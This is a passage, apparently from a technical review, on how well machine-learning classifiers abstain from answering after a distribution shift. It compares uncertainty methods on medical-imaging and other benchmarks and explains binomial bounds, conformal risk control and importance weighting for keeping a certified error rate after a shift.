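A later paper gives better evidence about the uncertainty itself. Fischer and Özkan Elsen (2026), in *VIDS-Seg*, adapted the method to outline the heart's left ventricle in ultrasound images. They trained it on adults and tested it on children. All the methods drew noticeably worse outlines for infants than for older children, so the authors treated infants as the shifted group. For each image, they correlated the uncertainty at every pixel with the error there:

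| Correlation between uncertainty and error | Infants | Older children |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Adaptive prior | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Ensemble, rescaled | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Adaptive prior, rescaled | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The rescaled rows use temperature scaling, which divides a network's output scores by one number, fitted here on adult scans. This method is unrelated to cold posteriors. The adaptive prior outperformed the ensemble in every comparison, and the difference was statistically significant for both groups.

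However, after rescaling, the method's lead was 0.08 for infants and 0.11 for older children. If its advantage came from recognising unfamiliar patients, the lead should have been larger for infants. The method may instead locate errors better in all images.

The correlation also describes where uncertainty lies within an image, not whether the whole image is more uncertain than others. A system that decides whether to pass an infant's scan to a doctor needs the image's overall uncertainty. Fischer and Özkan Elsen propose such an alert but do not test one, and they caution that the uncertainty estimates may not yet be good enough to serve as the only warning.

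## How well abstention works when inputs shift

After a shift, a clinic mainly needs to know what share of scans the system still answers and what share of those answers are wrong. Accuracy, calibration and the correlation between uncertainty and error are also relevant to abstention.

Suppose a clinic tests its system on 1,000 scans. The system answers 900 and makes 18 errors, so selective risk is 2%. The clinic then replaces its camera and keeps the same threshold. Of the next 1,000 scans, the system answers 800 and makes 96 errors. It now abstains twice as often, on 200 scans instead of 100, yet selective risk has risen to 12%. A clinic that monitored only the number of abstentions might conclude that abstention was working.

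### Fixed thresholds and re-ranked inputs

The whole risk–coverage curve shows more than a single threshold does. Suppose the clinic later obtains the true labels and sorts both sets of scans by confidence:

| Scans answered, most confident first | Errors before the shift | Selective risk before | Errors after the shift | Selective risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 0.4% | 30 | 6.0% |
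| 800 | 10 | 1.3% | 96 | 12.0% |
| 900 | 18 | 2.0% | 130 | 14.4% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 180 | 18.0% |

The confidence score still helps identify errors after the shift. Of the 200 withheld answers, 42% would have been wrong, compared with 12% of the others. But errors have become more common at every level of coverage. Even if the clinic answered only the half of the new scans with the highest confidence scores, selective risk would be three times its earlier level.

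A fixed threshold corresponds to some point on the new curve, but the curve alone does not show which one, because that depends on how far the shift lowers the scores. Most benchmarks avoid this issue by sorting the shifted inputs by confidence and withholding a chosen share, such as the least confident half, which sets a new threshold for the shifted data. A clinic could do the same with a batch of new scans if it only wanted to control how many it answers. To reach a target error rate, it would also need labels for those scans.

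Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, the AURC, which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. For $n$ inputs sorted from most to least confident, with $e_i = 1$ if the $i$th answer is wrong and 0 otherwise,

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i$$

An error in a confident answer counts heavily because it enters the average at almost every coverage, and at low coverage there are few other answers to dilute it. A newer measure, the AUGRC, reduces this effect by multiplying selective risk by coverage, which gives the wrong answers as a share of all inputs. Take four inputs, one of which the classifier gets wrong:

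| Position of the error | Selective risk after 1, 2, 3 and 4 answers | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident answer | 0, 0, 0, 1/4 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Most confident answer | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | 0.52 | 0.25 |

Both areas also depend on the classifier's overall accuracy. The excess AURC (E-AURC) subtracts the area that a perfect ranking would give, so it is zero in the upper row and 0.46 in the lower row. None of these areas measures how well a threshold set before a shift works after it.

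### Retinal scans from another country

Early work on uncertainty under shift did not centre on abstention. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured accuracy and calibration in what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. Deep ensembles did best and variational inference did worst, according to a later summary in *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023).

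Band, Rudner and colleagues tested abstention directly in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022). The networks had to decide whether an eye scan showed diabetic retinopathy serious enough to threaten sight. In the country-shift test, they trained 50-layer networks on 35,126 scans from the United States and tested them on 42,670 other American scans and 2,929 from India. The Indian scans came from different equipment and a different patient population, and had more visual noise.

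The uncertainty score was predictive entropy, averaged over five draws per sampled network. For each method, Band and colleagues withheld the most uncertain half or 70% of each test set and measured accuracy on the rest. These are the corresponding error rates for some of their 12 methods:

| Method | US, all answered | US, half withheld | India, all answered | India, half withheld | India, 70% withheld |
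|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 11.4% | 4.1% | 13.8% | 12.4% | 14.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 9.1% | 2.6% | 13.2% | 11.9% | 11.8% |
| Three dropout networks | 8.4% | 2.2% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 12.3% |
| Deep ensemble of three | 9.7% | 2.8% | 12.5% | 7.6% | 9.9% |
| Variational inference | 14.3% | 5.5% | 15.9% | 7.9% | 7.3% |
| Three variational networks | 12.2% | 4.6% | 13.0% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
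| Radial variational inference | 25.8% | 18.2% | 28.2% | 18.5% | 14.1% |

Sampling often beat the single network's confidence on the Indian scans. With half the scans withheld, the deep ensemble and the standard variational methods had much lower error rates than the single network. Dropout's advantage was too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs. Radial variational inference did worse than the single network except with 70% of the Indian scans withheld, when the two performed about equally.

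However, almost no method kept selective risk near its earlier level. The single network's error rate at half coverage tripled, and the deep ensemble's rose from 2.8% to 7.6%. Three variational networks came closest among the useful methods, where the error rate rose from 4.6% to 6.3%. Radial variational inference stayed at about 18%, an error rate few clinics would accept.

The American results did not predict the Indian ones well. The three dropout networks were the best of the 12 methods at half coverage in the United States but among the worst in India. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.21, and it fell to −0.36 without the two radial methods, which did badly in both countries. A clinic that chose its method by selective risk on familiar scans could easily have chosen one that did poorly on unfamiliar ones.

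A stricter threshold could also raise the error rate on the remaining scans. When the deep ensemble withheld 70% of scans instead of half, its error rate rose from 7.6% to 9.9%, because it was wrong on only about 4% of the additional scans it withheld. The single network did worse on its most confident 30% of scans than on the whole set.

#### A standard test that missed the failure

Band and colleagues also measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC) on the scans that remained after withholding. AUC here is the share of pairs of one diseased and one healthy scan in which the diseased scan gets the higher probability of disease. The single network's AUC was 92.2% on all the Indian scans, compared with 87.4% on the American ones. Withholding 70% of the Indian scans lowered it to 55.4%, close to chance.

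The paper concludes that for most methods, referring scans by uncertainty was no better than referring them at random. The AUC supports this, but the error rates are more mixed, since the deep ensemble and the variational methods still made fewer errors on the scans that remained. The single network would have an AUC near one half and 85% accuracy if its most confident answers were nearly all "healthy" and about 15% of those patients had the disease. This seems plausible, because about four in five training scans were healthy. The patients with the disease would then be wrongly told they were healthy without a doctor looking at their scans.

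The usual medical test did not reveal this problem. Britain's National Health Service asks automated screening to detect at least 85% of diseased eyes and clear at least 80% of healthy ones. Only the dropout methods met this standard on the American scans, but nearly every method met it on the Indian ones.

#### A shift in severity

In the benchmark's other test, the training scans showed moderate disease at most, and the 3,524 shifted scans all showed severe or proliferative disease. Abstention worked much better in this test, and accuracy rose steadily as the system abstained on more scans. Dropout made no errors once it abstained on about half the scans, while the single network had to abstain on around 70%. Other variational methods did worse than the single network, although some of them had been the most reliable on the Indian scans.

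Dropout therefore kept selective risk at least as low as before at half coverage. But every patient in this shifted set was ill, so the only possible error was a missed case, and severe disease often looks like a stronger form of moderate disease. The result is encouraging for a shift towards more obvious cases, but less informative about a new camera that changes how both healthy and diseased eyes look.

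Band and colleagues describe a pipeline that compares each scan's uncertainty with a reference threshold, but their tests rank the shifted scans against each other instead. They suggest that a clinic could use the severity curve to find the required referral rate. The clinic would need labelled scans from after the shift to draw that curve for its own patients.

### Brain lesions, ship engines and the 2023 evaluation

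*Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) extended the evidence to two very different tasks. One was outlining multiple sclerosis lesions in three-dimensional brain scans. The networks trained on 33 scans from France and the Netherlands. The shifted test set had 74 scans from Lausanne, Switzerland, taken on a different scanner and labelled by different annotators.

They used an error-retention curve. Starting with the most uncertain predictions, they replaced the network's output with the correct answer and tracked the error that remained over the whole set. For right-or-wrong answers, the area under this curve is the same as the AUGRC. For lesions, the error depends on the overlap between the predicted outline and the experts', and the replacement happens at the level of voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan. Lower areas are better:

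| Model | Area before the shift | Area after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Single convolutional network | 2.77 | 9.87 |
| Ensemble of five | 1.76 | 7.40 |
| Single transformer-based network | 1.95 | 6.47 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.63 | 2.88 |

The ensembles did better than single networks before and after the shift, but they deteriorated more in relative terms. The best ensemble's area grew by a factor of 4.6, compared with 3.3 for a single network of the same type.

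Some of the ensembles' advantage may come from the choice of score, since the single networks used entropy and the ensembles used a measure of disagreement. One comparison suggests that disagreement helped to locate errors. On the Lausanne scans, averaging five dropout passes made the outlines worse, lowering the overlap score from 54.4% to 50.1%, but the area still improved from 9.71 to 7.89.

The other task was to predict a cargo ship's engine power from its speed, draught and the weather. Malinin and colleagues trained on over half a million records from one ship and made the shifted set from later periods and stronger winds. For an ensemble of ten standard networks, typical errors grew by about half under the shift, from 1,264 to 1,928 kilowatts. The ensemble had a 13% smaller area under the error-retention curve than a single network, so sampling helped overall. But this figure pools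 familiar and shifted records, so it cannot show whether selective error stayed near its earlier level.

An extra test used simulated engine power for 2.5 million combinations of conditions, many rare at sea. A symbolic model, which is less flexible than a neural network, had a typical error of 1,204 kilowatts, compared with 1,427 for the neural ensemble. But the neural ensemble had the slightly smaller area, 4.20 against 4.41, because its uncertainty estimates were better at identifying its worst errors. A less accurate model can therefore be the better choice if a person can take over the uncertain cases.

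*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes that when a model predicts a quantity, its prediction intervals may become too wide under shift to inform a decision, even if they come with a guarantee. It concludes that the system then needs a reliable way to abstain.

Seligmann and colleagues tested a wider range of recent Bayesian methods on six tasks with real shifts, including wildlife photographs from new camera locations and product reviews by new reviewers. For image classification, ensembles were more accurate and less overconfident than methods that cover a single mode. For text, where every network started from the same pre-trained language model, ensembles brought almost no benefit. They suspect that all the members ended up in the same mode, in which case the members' agreement on an unfamiliar input would be little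 evidence that their prediction was correct.

The 2023 evaluation reports accuracy and calibration but not selective risk, so it doesn't show whether sampling improved abstention or whether risk stayed near its earlier level. Its main calibration measure sorts answers into bins and adds up the signed differences between accuracy and confidence. With each bin weighted by its size, the sum equals overall accuracy minus average confidence. A network that assigns 80% confidence to every input and is right 80% of the time gets a perfect score of zero, although its confidence can't help decide which inputs to abstain on.

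### Newer clinical and tabular results

Results from 2026 support ensembles but raise doubts about disagreement as the confidence score. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) compares three uncertainty scores. The study had chosen mutual information as its primary score because it measures disagreement within the ensemble, but mutual information ranked the errors worst:

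| Score | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.045 | 0.030 |
| Variance of the predictions | 0.036 | 0.026 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.031 | 0.023 |

Selective risk, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 4.5% with mutual information and 3.1% with the maximum probability. The difference was well outside the margin of error. This fits the earlier example of the blurred eye scan, where all the draws agreed even though the label was uncertain. Because these figures come from cross-validation folds, they measure how well the scores rank errors but not how the scores respond to data from a new hospital.

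Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, are more positive about variance. They start from the observation that a network's confidence in the same image can vary greatly between training runs. For each image, they fit a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities, to the outputs of an ensemble. If $\bar p_k$ is the fitted average for class $k$ and $\alpha_0$ measures how tightly the outputs cluster, the total variance is

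$$\frac{1 - \sum_k \bar p_k^2}{\alpha_0 + 1}$$

They report that abstaining on high-variance inputs works at least as well as evidential deep learning, which trains one network to output the Dirichlet distribution directly. Comparing it with the ensemble's own top averaged probability would be a stronger test. When all the networks agree, $\alpha_0$ becomes very large and the variance approaches zero, so this score would also rate the blurred scan as safe to answer.

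Some results on tabular data suggest that sampling helps more after a shift. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) tests BatchEnsemble, an ensemble whose members share most of their weights to save computing resources, alongside deep ensembles and dropout. The shifted test data came from the tails of the input distribution. On two of the datasets, Adult and Phoneme, the sampled methods had a clearer advantage over the single network at low coverage than they had on familiar data. This agrees with the ship-power results, but it only compares the methods with each other and does not show that any method's selective risk stayed as low as it was before the shift.

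The case for ensembles still holds when the newer results are considered alongside the older benchmarks. However, the newer results suggest that a system should usually decide whether to abstain based on the averaged prediction rather than on disagreement among the individual predictions. The lesion results are a partial exception, since disagreement seemed to help there.

### The gap to ideal abstention

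Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a system with an ideal one that has the same classifier but ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. If the classifier is right on a share $a$ of all inputs, the ideal accuracy at coverage $c$ is

$$\overline{\mathrm{acc}}(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

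The selective classification gap, $\Delta(c)$, is this ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy at the same coverage. The area under $\Delta(c)$ over all coverages is the E-AURC. After the shift in the clinic example, the classifier is right on 82% of scans. At 80% coverage, an ideal ranking would make no errors, so the gap is the classifier's entire 12% error rate at that coverage. At 90% coverage, even an ideal ranking would have to include 80 wrong answers, and the gap is 5.6 percentage points.

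Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by a sum of terms:

| Source of the gap | What it measures | Some suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Errors that even the best possible classifier would make on the answered inputs | Repeated labels; training that tolerates wrong labels |
| Limits of the classifier | Its additional errors on those inputs | A larger or pre-trained network |
| Ranking | Accuracy lost by answering the wrong selection of inputs | Ensembles; a second network that predicts errors |
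| Finite data | Chance variation in the test results | A larger validation set |
| Training and shift | Incomplete training, and differences between training and test data | Adaptation to the new data; reweighting of the training data |

The printed formula for the classifier's limits appears to contain a mistake. It compares the chance that the classifier is right with the probability of label 1, so a correct and nearly certain answer of label 0 counts as a large error. The paper's description implies that the formula should use the best achievable chance of being right instead of the probability of label 1.

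With that correction, noise and the classifier's limits already add up to the entire selective risk on the answered inputs. Suppose noise causes 24 of the clinic's 96 errors and the classifier's limits cause the other 72. These contribute 3 and 9 points, which make up the whole 12-point gap. If the best selection of 800 scans would have contained only 40 errors, ranking adds another 7 points, for a total of 19. The bound is still valid, but the terms overlap because a poor ranking lets in the same errors that the other terms count. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms interact. The list is useful for finding possible causes, but its terms are not separate shares of the gap.

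#### Calibration and ranking

Their most useful result for abstention is that better calibration often doesn't improve the ranking of inputs by confidence. If a clinic lowers every confidence score but keeps the scores in the same order, the system still answers the same scans at a given coverage and makes the same errors. Calibration matters when the threshold is a probability, as in Chow's rule, because the corrected scores change how many scans pass.

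Temperature scaling, with a divisor of $T$, cannot change the order when there are only two labels. With three or more it can. In the paper's example, one input has raw scores of $-2$, $-3$ and $-3$, and another has $0$, $-0.1$ and $-3$:

| | Confidence in the first input | Confidence in the second input |
|---|---|---|
| $T = 1$ | 0.576 | 0.512 |
| $T = 3$ | 0.411 | 0.428 |

Such swaps require unusual combinations of scores. In tests with three networks on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left the gap nearly unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most. These tests had no shift, so they show only that sampling beat a single network on familiar images.

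Rabanser and Papernot also trained a small second network to predict each classifier's errors from its internal features. If this network predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the classifier's confidence ranking could be improved. On CIFAR-100, the second network predicted errors clearly better than the confidence of single networks, but barely better than that of ensembles. A clinic with labelled scans could run the same check on its own system.

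A network can fail completely and still have low calibration error. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki show a training run in which the network came to give all classes nearly equal probabilities. Its accuracy fell to chance, and its calibration error was small because its low confidence matched that accuracy.

The evidence on noise is harder to interpret. In a supplementary test of a small language model on multiple-choice questions, the E-AURC was 0.018 for the easiest quarter and 0.316 for the noisiest. Rabanser and Papernot selected these quarters by the agreement between people and language models, so the "noisy" questions may include many that have a clear answer but are hard for a language model.

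#### The effect of shift on the gap

Rabanser and Papernot tested abstention under shift on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption and on Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset of tissue images whose test images come from a different hospital. The accuracy–coverage curve fell further below the ideal as the corruption became stronger, and the change of hospital also widened this gap. They conclude that abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs.

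A higher overall error rate can widen the gap even if the ranking is no worse. If the scores were random, the gap at 80% coverage would equal the overall error rate, so in the clinic's example it would grow from 5 points before the shift to 18 after it, although the ranking would be equally useless in both cases. A measure such as the AUC between right and wrong answers is needed to tell whether the ranking itself got worse. For a user who needs few errors, a wider gap is still a problem, whatever its cause.

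The paper sets an upper bound on the effect of shift, using the largest difference between training and test averages over a class of functions. A large difference therefore allows a large loss but doesn't guarantee one. For example, patients with more obvious disease may differ greatly from the training patients and still be easier to diagnose.

The Camelyon17 result may be partly due to batch normalisation layers, which use statistics from the training data. Seligmann and colleagues found that much of the loss of accuracy on Camelyon17 came from these layers, and they left the dataset out of their main comparison for this reason. If the same applies here, replacing the layers might help more than a better confidence score would.

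### Scores built for shift

Alvin Heng and Harold Soh, in *Know When to Abstain*, start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best way to decide between two explanations for an observation. Let $p_{\text{right}}(x)$ be the density of the inputs that the classifier gets right, and $p_{\text{wrong}}(x)$ the density of those it gets wrong. The lemma states that the best rule answers when

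$$\frac{p_{\text{right}}(x)}{p_{\text{wrong}}(x)} \ge \lambda$$

for some threshold $\lambda$. No other rule that lets through the same share of the wrong answers can let through more of the right ones.

Bayes' rule connects this ratio to the probability that the classifier is right about a given input:

$$\frac{p_{\text{right}}(x)}{p_{\text{wrong}}(x)} = \frac{P(\text{right} \mid x)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid x)} \times \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}$$

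The last factor is the same for every input, so the ratio ranks inputs exactly as the probability of a correct answer does. Under covariate shift, neither the classifier nor the relation between input and label changes, so the classifier's chance of being right about any particular scan stays the same. If the clinic knew the exact ratio, ranking by it would remain ideal on scans from the new camera.

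In practice, someone has to estimate the ratio from inputs with known labels. Suppose a certain kind of scan makes up 2% of the scans the clinic's classifier got right before the shift and 20% of those it got wrong. The ratio is then 0.1. If the classifier got 950 scans right and 50 wrong, those percentages represent only 19 and 10 scans, so the estimate is crude but usable. For a kind of scan that the old camera never produced, both counts are zero, so the data can't provide an estimate. The method then depends on its assumption about how the ratio extends to new inputs.

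Heng and Soh show that several existing confidence scores approximate such a ratio, and they propose new ones based on the same principle. They report that the new scores consistently outperform existing ones under covariate shift. The principle does not require posterior draws, so a single network with a better score may provide part of the improvement that users seek from sampling. But a better ranking does not determine where to put the threshold. Selective risk can still rise if the new inputs are harder on average, even when every scan has the correct score.

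### The untested link to R-hat and ESS

None of the abstention results above includes R-hat or ESS. The sampled methods in these benchmarks are mainly ensembles, dropout and variational inference, which don't produce the Markov chains that these diagnostics assess. Seligmann and colleagues left out MCMC because it requires so much computation. Rabanser and Papernot recommend "convergence diagnostics", by which they mean training and validation loss curves.

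No study has tested whether a lower R-hat or a higher ESS goes with fewer errors among the answers a system gives after a shift. The HMC study by Izmailov and colleagues came closest, reporting R-hat for clean images and accuracy on corrupted ones, but it did not report selective risk. Better R-hat and ESS values could even go with more errors, since HMC followed the posterior most closely and was the least accurate method on corrupted images.

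A direct test would set an abstention threshold on clean images, apply it to corrupted ones, and compare the error rates of answers whose top averaged probability had a high R-hat with those whose R-hat was low. The answers compared would need to have similar confidence. Otherwise, R-hat might appear to predict errors only because chains disagree more often about uncertain images, for which the system would have withheld its answers anyway.

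## Setting a threshold that keeps its error rate after a shift

A clinic can limit the error rate of its system's answers without knowing whether the sampler worked. It needs calibration data, which are labelled scans not used to train the classifier or its confidence score.

### From labelled scans to a guaranteed error rate

Suppose that $m$ calibration scans score above a fixed threshold and the classifier gets $k$ of them wrong. The observed error rate, $k/m$, may be low by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore use an upper bound $b$, which solves

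$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}\,b^j(1-b)^{m-j} = \delta$$

If the true selective risk were $b$, the clinic would see $k$ or fewer errors with probability only $\delta$. The true risk is therefore at most $b$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration scans. The earlier clinic answered 900 scans and made 18 errors, so its observed risk was 2%. With $\delta = 5\%$, the bound $b$ is about 3.0%.

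To find a threshold for a target risk, their algorithm runs a binary search:

1. Sort the calibration inputs by confidence.
2. Take the middle score as the threshold, count the answers and errors above it, and compute $b$, with $\delta$ divided by the number of steps in the search.
3. If $b$ is below the target, try a lower threshold, which answers more inputs. Otherwise, try a higher one.
4. Halve the remaining range at each step, and return the last threshold with its bound.

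A search over 1,000 scans takes ten steps, and dividing $\delta$ by ten raises the clinic's bound from 3.0% to 3.5%. The guarantee applies to the returned bound, which can exceed the target if the score ranks inputs badly, so the user has to check the bound against the target.

On CIFAR-10, with about 5,000 calibration images and $\delta = 0.1\%$, a target error rate of 1% gave 78.6% coverage and a 0.92% error rate on separate test images. A target of 5% gave 96.0% coverage and a 4.86% error rate.

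The proof treats the thresholds in the search as if they were fixed beforehand, although the labels determine which ones the search visits. *ShiftGuard*, a test of five confidence scores for image classifiers, avoids this problem by fixing 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size in advance and dividing $\delta$ by 315. Dividing $\delta$ loosens the bound. One of the rules accepted 846 calibration images with 15 errors (1.8%) and had a bound of 4.0%. The bound would have been 2.7% if that rule had been the only one fixed in advance.

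*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses Learn-then-Test, which does not need to divide $\delta$ among the thresholds. It tests thresholds from the strictest to the most lenient and stops at the first failure. It can certify a threshold that is too lenient only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. But the strictest thresholds accept few inputs, so their bounds are wide. In one run, the first candidate failed and ended the search, although later ones would have passed.

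### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, limits the average loss instead. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention. With $n$ calibration inputs and a target $\alpha$, the system uses the most lenient threshold at which

$$\frac{(\text{wrong answers on the calibration inputs}) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

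The added 1 covers the case where the new input also receives a wrong answer. With 1,000 scans and a target of 2%, the threshold can let through at most 19 wrong answers. Including the new scan, there are at most 20 wrong answers among 1,001 scans. If all the scans come from the same distribution, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that it receives a wrong answer is at most $20/1{,}001$.

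The 2% target limits wrong answers as a share of all inputs, not selective risk, which is the share of answered inputs that the system gets wrong. A system that gives an answer for only 100 of every 1,000 scans and gets 20 of those wrong meets the target, but its selective risk is 20%.

Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, extend the method to the average loss per answer in a batch of new inputs. For each input $j$, they use the calibration data to compute a non-negative number $E_j$. They construct it so that its product with the unknown loss $L_j$, which lies between 0 and 1, averages at most 1. In a batch of $m$ inputs, the system answers the largest group of $k$ inputs for which every $E_j$ is at least $m/(\alpha k)$. Then

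$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\ \text{answered}} L_j \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L_j E_j$$

and the right-hand side averages at most $\alpha$. The loss can be a cost or the size of an error, which is useful when some mistakes matter more than others.

This guarantee is weaker than the binomial one because it holds only on average over possible calibration sets and batches. A clinic with an unlucky calibration set may exceed the target for as long as it uses that set. A batch with no answers also counts as zero loss.

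### Weighting the calibration data after a shift

Both kinds of guarantee assume that calibration data and later inputs come from the same distribution. The binomial bound requires independent samples, while the conformal methods need only exchangeability, meaning that every order of the calibration and later inputs is equally likely. A new camera breaks both assumptions. The 3.0% bound was correct for the old scans but doesn't limit the risk on the new ones.

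Under covariate shift, a repair is possible. Write $p(x)$ for the density of inputs in the calibration data and $q(x)$ for their density in use. Each calibration input receives the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

so an input that is three times as likely after the shift counts three times. With $e_i$ marking wrong answers as before, the estimated selective risk after the shift is

$$\hat R_q(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,\kappa(x_i)\ge\tau} w(x_i)\,e_i}{\sum_{i:\,\kappa(x_i)\ge\tau} w(x_i)}$$

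Suppose a clinic has 1,000 labelled scans, 950 from its main camera and 50 from a portable one. A second clinic takes 9.5% of its scans with the main camera and 90.5% with the portable one. The weights are $0.095/0.95 = 0.1$ for the main camera and $0.905/0.05 = 18.1$ for the portable one. If the system answers every scan and gets ten wrong from the main camera and five from the portable one, the unweighted error rate is 1.5%. The weighted rate is

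$$\frac{10\times0.1 + 5\times18.1}{950\times0.1+50\times18.1} = \frac{91.5}{1{,}000} = 9.15\%$$

A single extra error from the portable camera would raise this to almost 11%.

#### The importance-weighted sample size

The estimate is unstable because it depends mainly on 50 scans. The importance-weighted sample size measures this loss of information. If every $e_i$ has the same variance $\sigma^2$, the weighted average has variance $\sigma^2\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$, while an ordinary average of $n$ points has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives

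$$n_w = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{950\times0.1^2 + 50\times18.1^2} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{16{,}390} \approx 61$$

The 1,000 scans therefore provide about as much information as 61 equally weighted ones. Even with no errors, 61 scans would give a 95% upper bound of 4.8% on the error rate, so the clinic could barely certify a target of 5%. In the error bound from Rabanser and Papernot, the term for finite data is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so replacing 1,000 with 61 makes it about four times as large. These figures are rough, because the binomial formula does not strictly apply to weighted data.

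Bai and Jin give an exact guarantee for known weights. For right-or-wrong answers, their limit on wrong answers as a share of all inputs adds up the weights of the errors instead of counting them, and includes the new input's own weight as if it were an error:

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,\kappa(x_i)\ge\tau} w(x_i)\,e_i + w(x_{\text{new}})}{\sum_i w(x_i) + w(x_{\text{new}})} \le \alpha$$

If the new scan comes from the portable camera and the target is 5%, the threshold can let through at most one wrong answer on the portable camera's calibration scans. A second would raise the ratio to at least $54.3/1{,}018.1$, or 5.3%.

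*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider class of losses. Its error term grows in proportion to the largest possible weight, so if a rare kind of input becomes common, the guarantee can become useless even if the rest of the data hardly change.

*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses shrinking the weights by raising them to a power, which makes estimates more stable but corrects less of the shift. With a power of one half, the clinic's weights become about 0.32 and 4.25, and $n_w$ rises from 61 to 263. But the portable camera then has only 41% of the total weight, and the estimated error rate falls from 9.15% to 4.8%. Shrinking the weights may help to train a model, but the resulting error estimate is misleading for certifying a threshold, because the second clinic doesn't have that mixture of scans.

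### Why neither sample size can replace the other

Many authors call $n_w$ the effective sample size too, which invites confusion with the ESS of a chain. The two measure different things:

| | ESS of a chain | Importance-weighted sample size |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Sampled networks | Labelled calibration inputs |
| Why it is below the nominal number | Neighbouring draws are correlated | A few inputs have most of the weight |
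| What it makes precise | The averaged probability for one scan | The estimated error rate over many scans |
| What increases it | A longer or better-mixing chain | More labels for the kinds of input that the shift made common |

Suppose the clinic's sampler has an ESS of 20. Running it until the ESS reaches 2,000 would make each scan's confidence score more precise, but the error rate would still be estimated from the equivalent of 61 labelled scans. Labelling 10,000 more scans would make the error rate estimate more precise but would not change the Monte Carlo error in each score.

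A low ESS does not invalidate the guarantee, as long as the system computes scores the same way for calibration and new scans. Noisy scores rank the scans less well, so the system has to abstain on more of them to meet the target. The calibration labels already reflect this effect. A low $n_w$, however, weakens the evidence that the threshold meets the target.

### Shifts that weighting cannot repair

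In practice, the weights are unknown and have to be estimated. A common method is to train a second classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from new ones, which requires no disease labels. If the two samples have equal size and the second classifier gives an input a probability $r$ of being new, its weight is $r/(1-r)$. With estimated weights, Bai and Jin's guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, as the estimates approach the true weights. They also give a version whose guarantee holds in this limit if either the weights or a model of the expected loss is correct. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* leaves a finite-sample guarantee for estimated weights to future work.

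More data from the same sources do not help where $p(x)$ is zero. If the second clinic uses a third camera that is missing from the calibration data, the ratio for that camera's scans is infinite, and there are no labelled scans from it to weight. The estimated risk then covers only the cameras in the calibration data.

The importance-weighted sample size may not reveal that the calibration data miss some of the new inputs. Suppose half the new scans come from the third camera, which is absent from the calibration data, and the other half have the same mixture as the calibration data. Every calibration scan then has a weight of 0.5, and because the weights are equal, $n_w = 1{,}000$, as if nothing had changed. R-hat can similarly look perfect when every chain has missed the same mode. The average weight is a better warning. It should be 1 if the calibration data cover all the new inputs,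 and 0.5 means they cover only half. The clinic could abstain on every scan from the third camera, but it would need labels for some of them to answer any with a guarantee.

Weighting also fails if the relation between input and label changes. Suppose doctors adopt a stricter definition of the disease while the patients and cameras stay the same. All the weights equal 1, and the classifier gives the same scores as before. The new definition doesn't affect the scans themselves, so no calculation on unlabelled scans can detect the change.

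New labels can show whether the error rate has risen. If the error rate among answers was 2%, the clinic could have doctors check 50 randomly chosen answers and raise an alarm if at least four are wrong. The chance of an alarm is about 2% if the error rate hasn't changed and about 87% if it has risen to 12%. If the clinic repeats the check as labels arrive, it needs a confidence sequence or a similar correction. The checks must include scans that the system answered, because the labels doctors already give to withheld scans are little help in estimating errors above the threshold.

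A change in label proportions is easier to detect because it usually changes how often the classifier predicts each label. Saeed and colleagues tested this with two language models that choose from a list of options. Detectors based on confidence or on unfamiliar text detected the change in at most 1% of the simulated streams, because each input still looked ordinary. A test that counted predicted labels detected it in 95% of the streams with the smaller model and 99% with the larger one, after about 36 inputs. Its false-alarm rates were 6% and 10%, above the intended 5%.

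### Tests of recent systems

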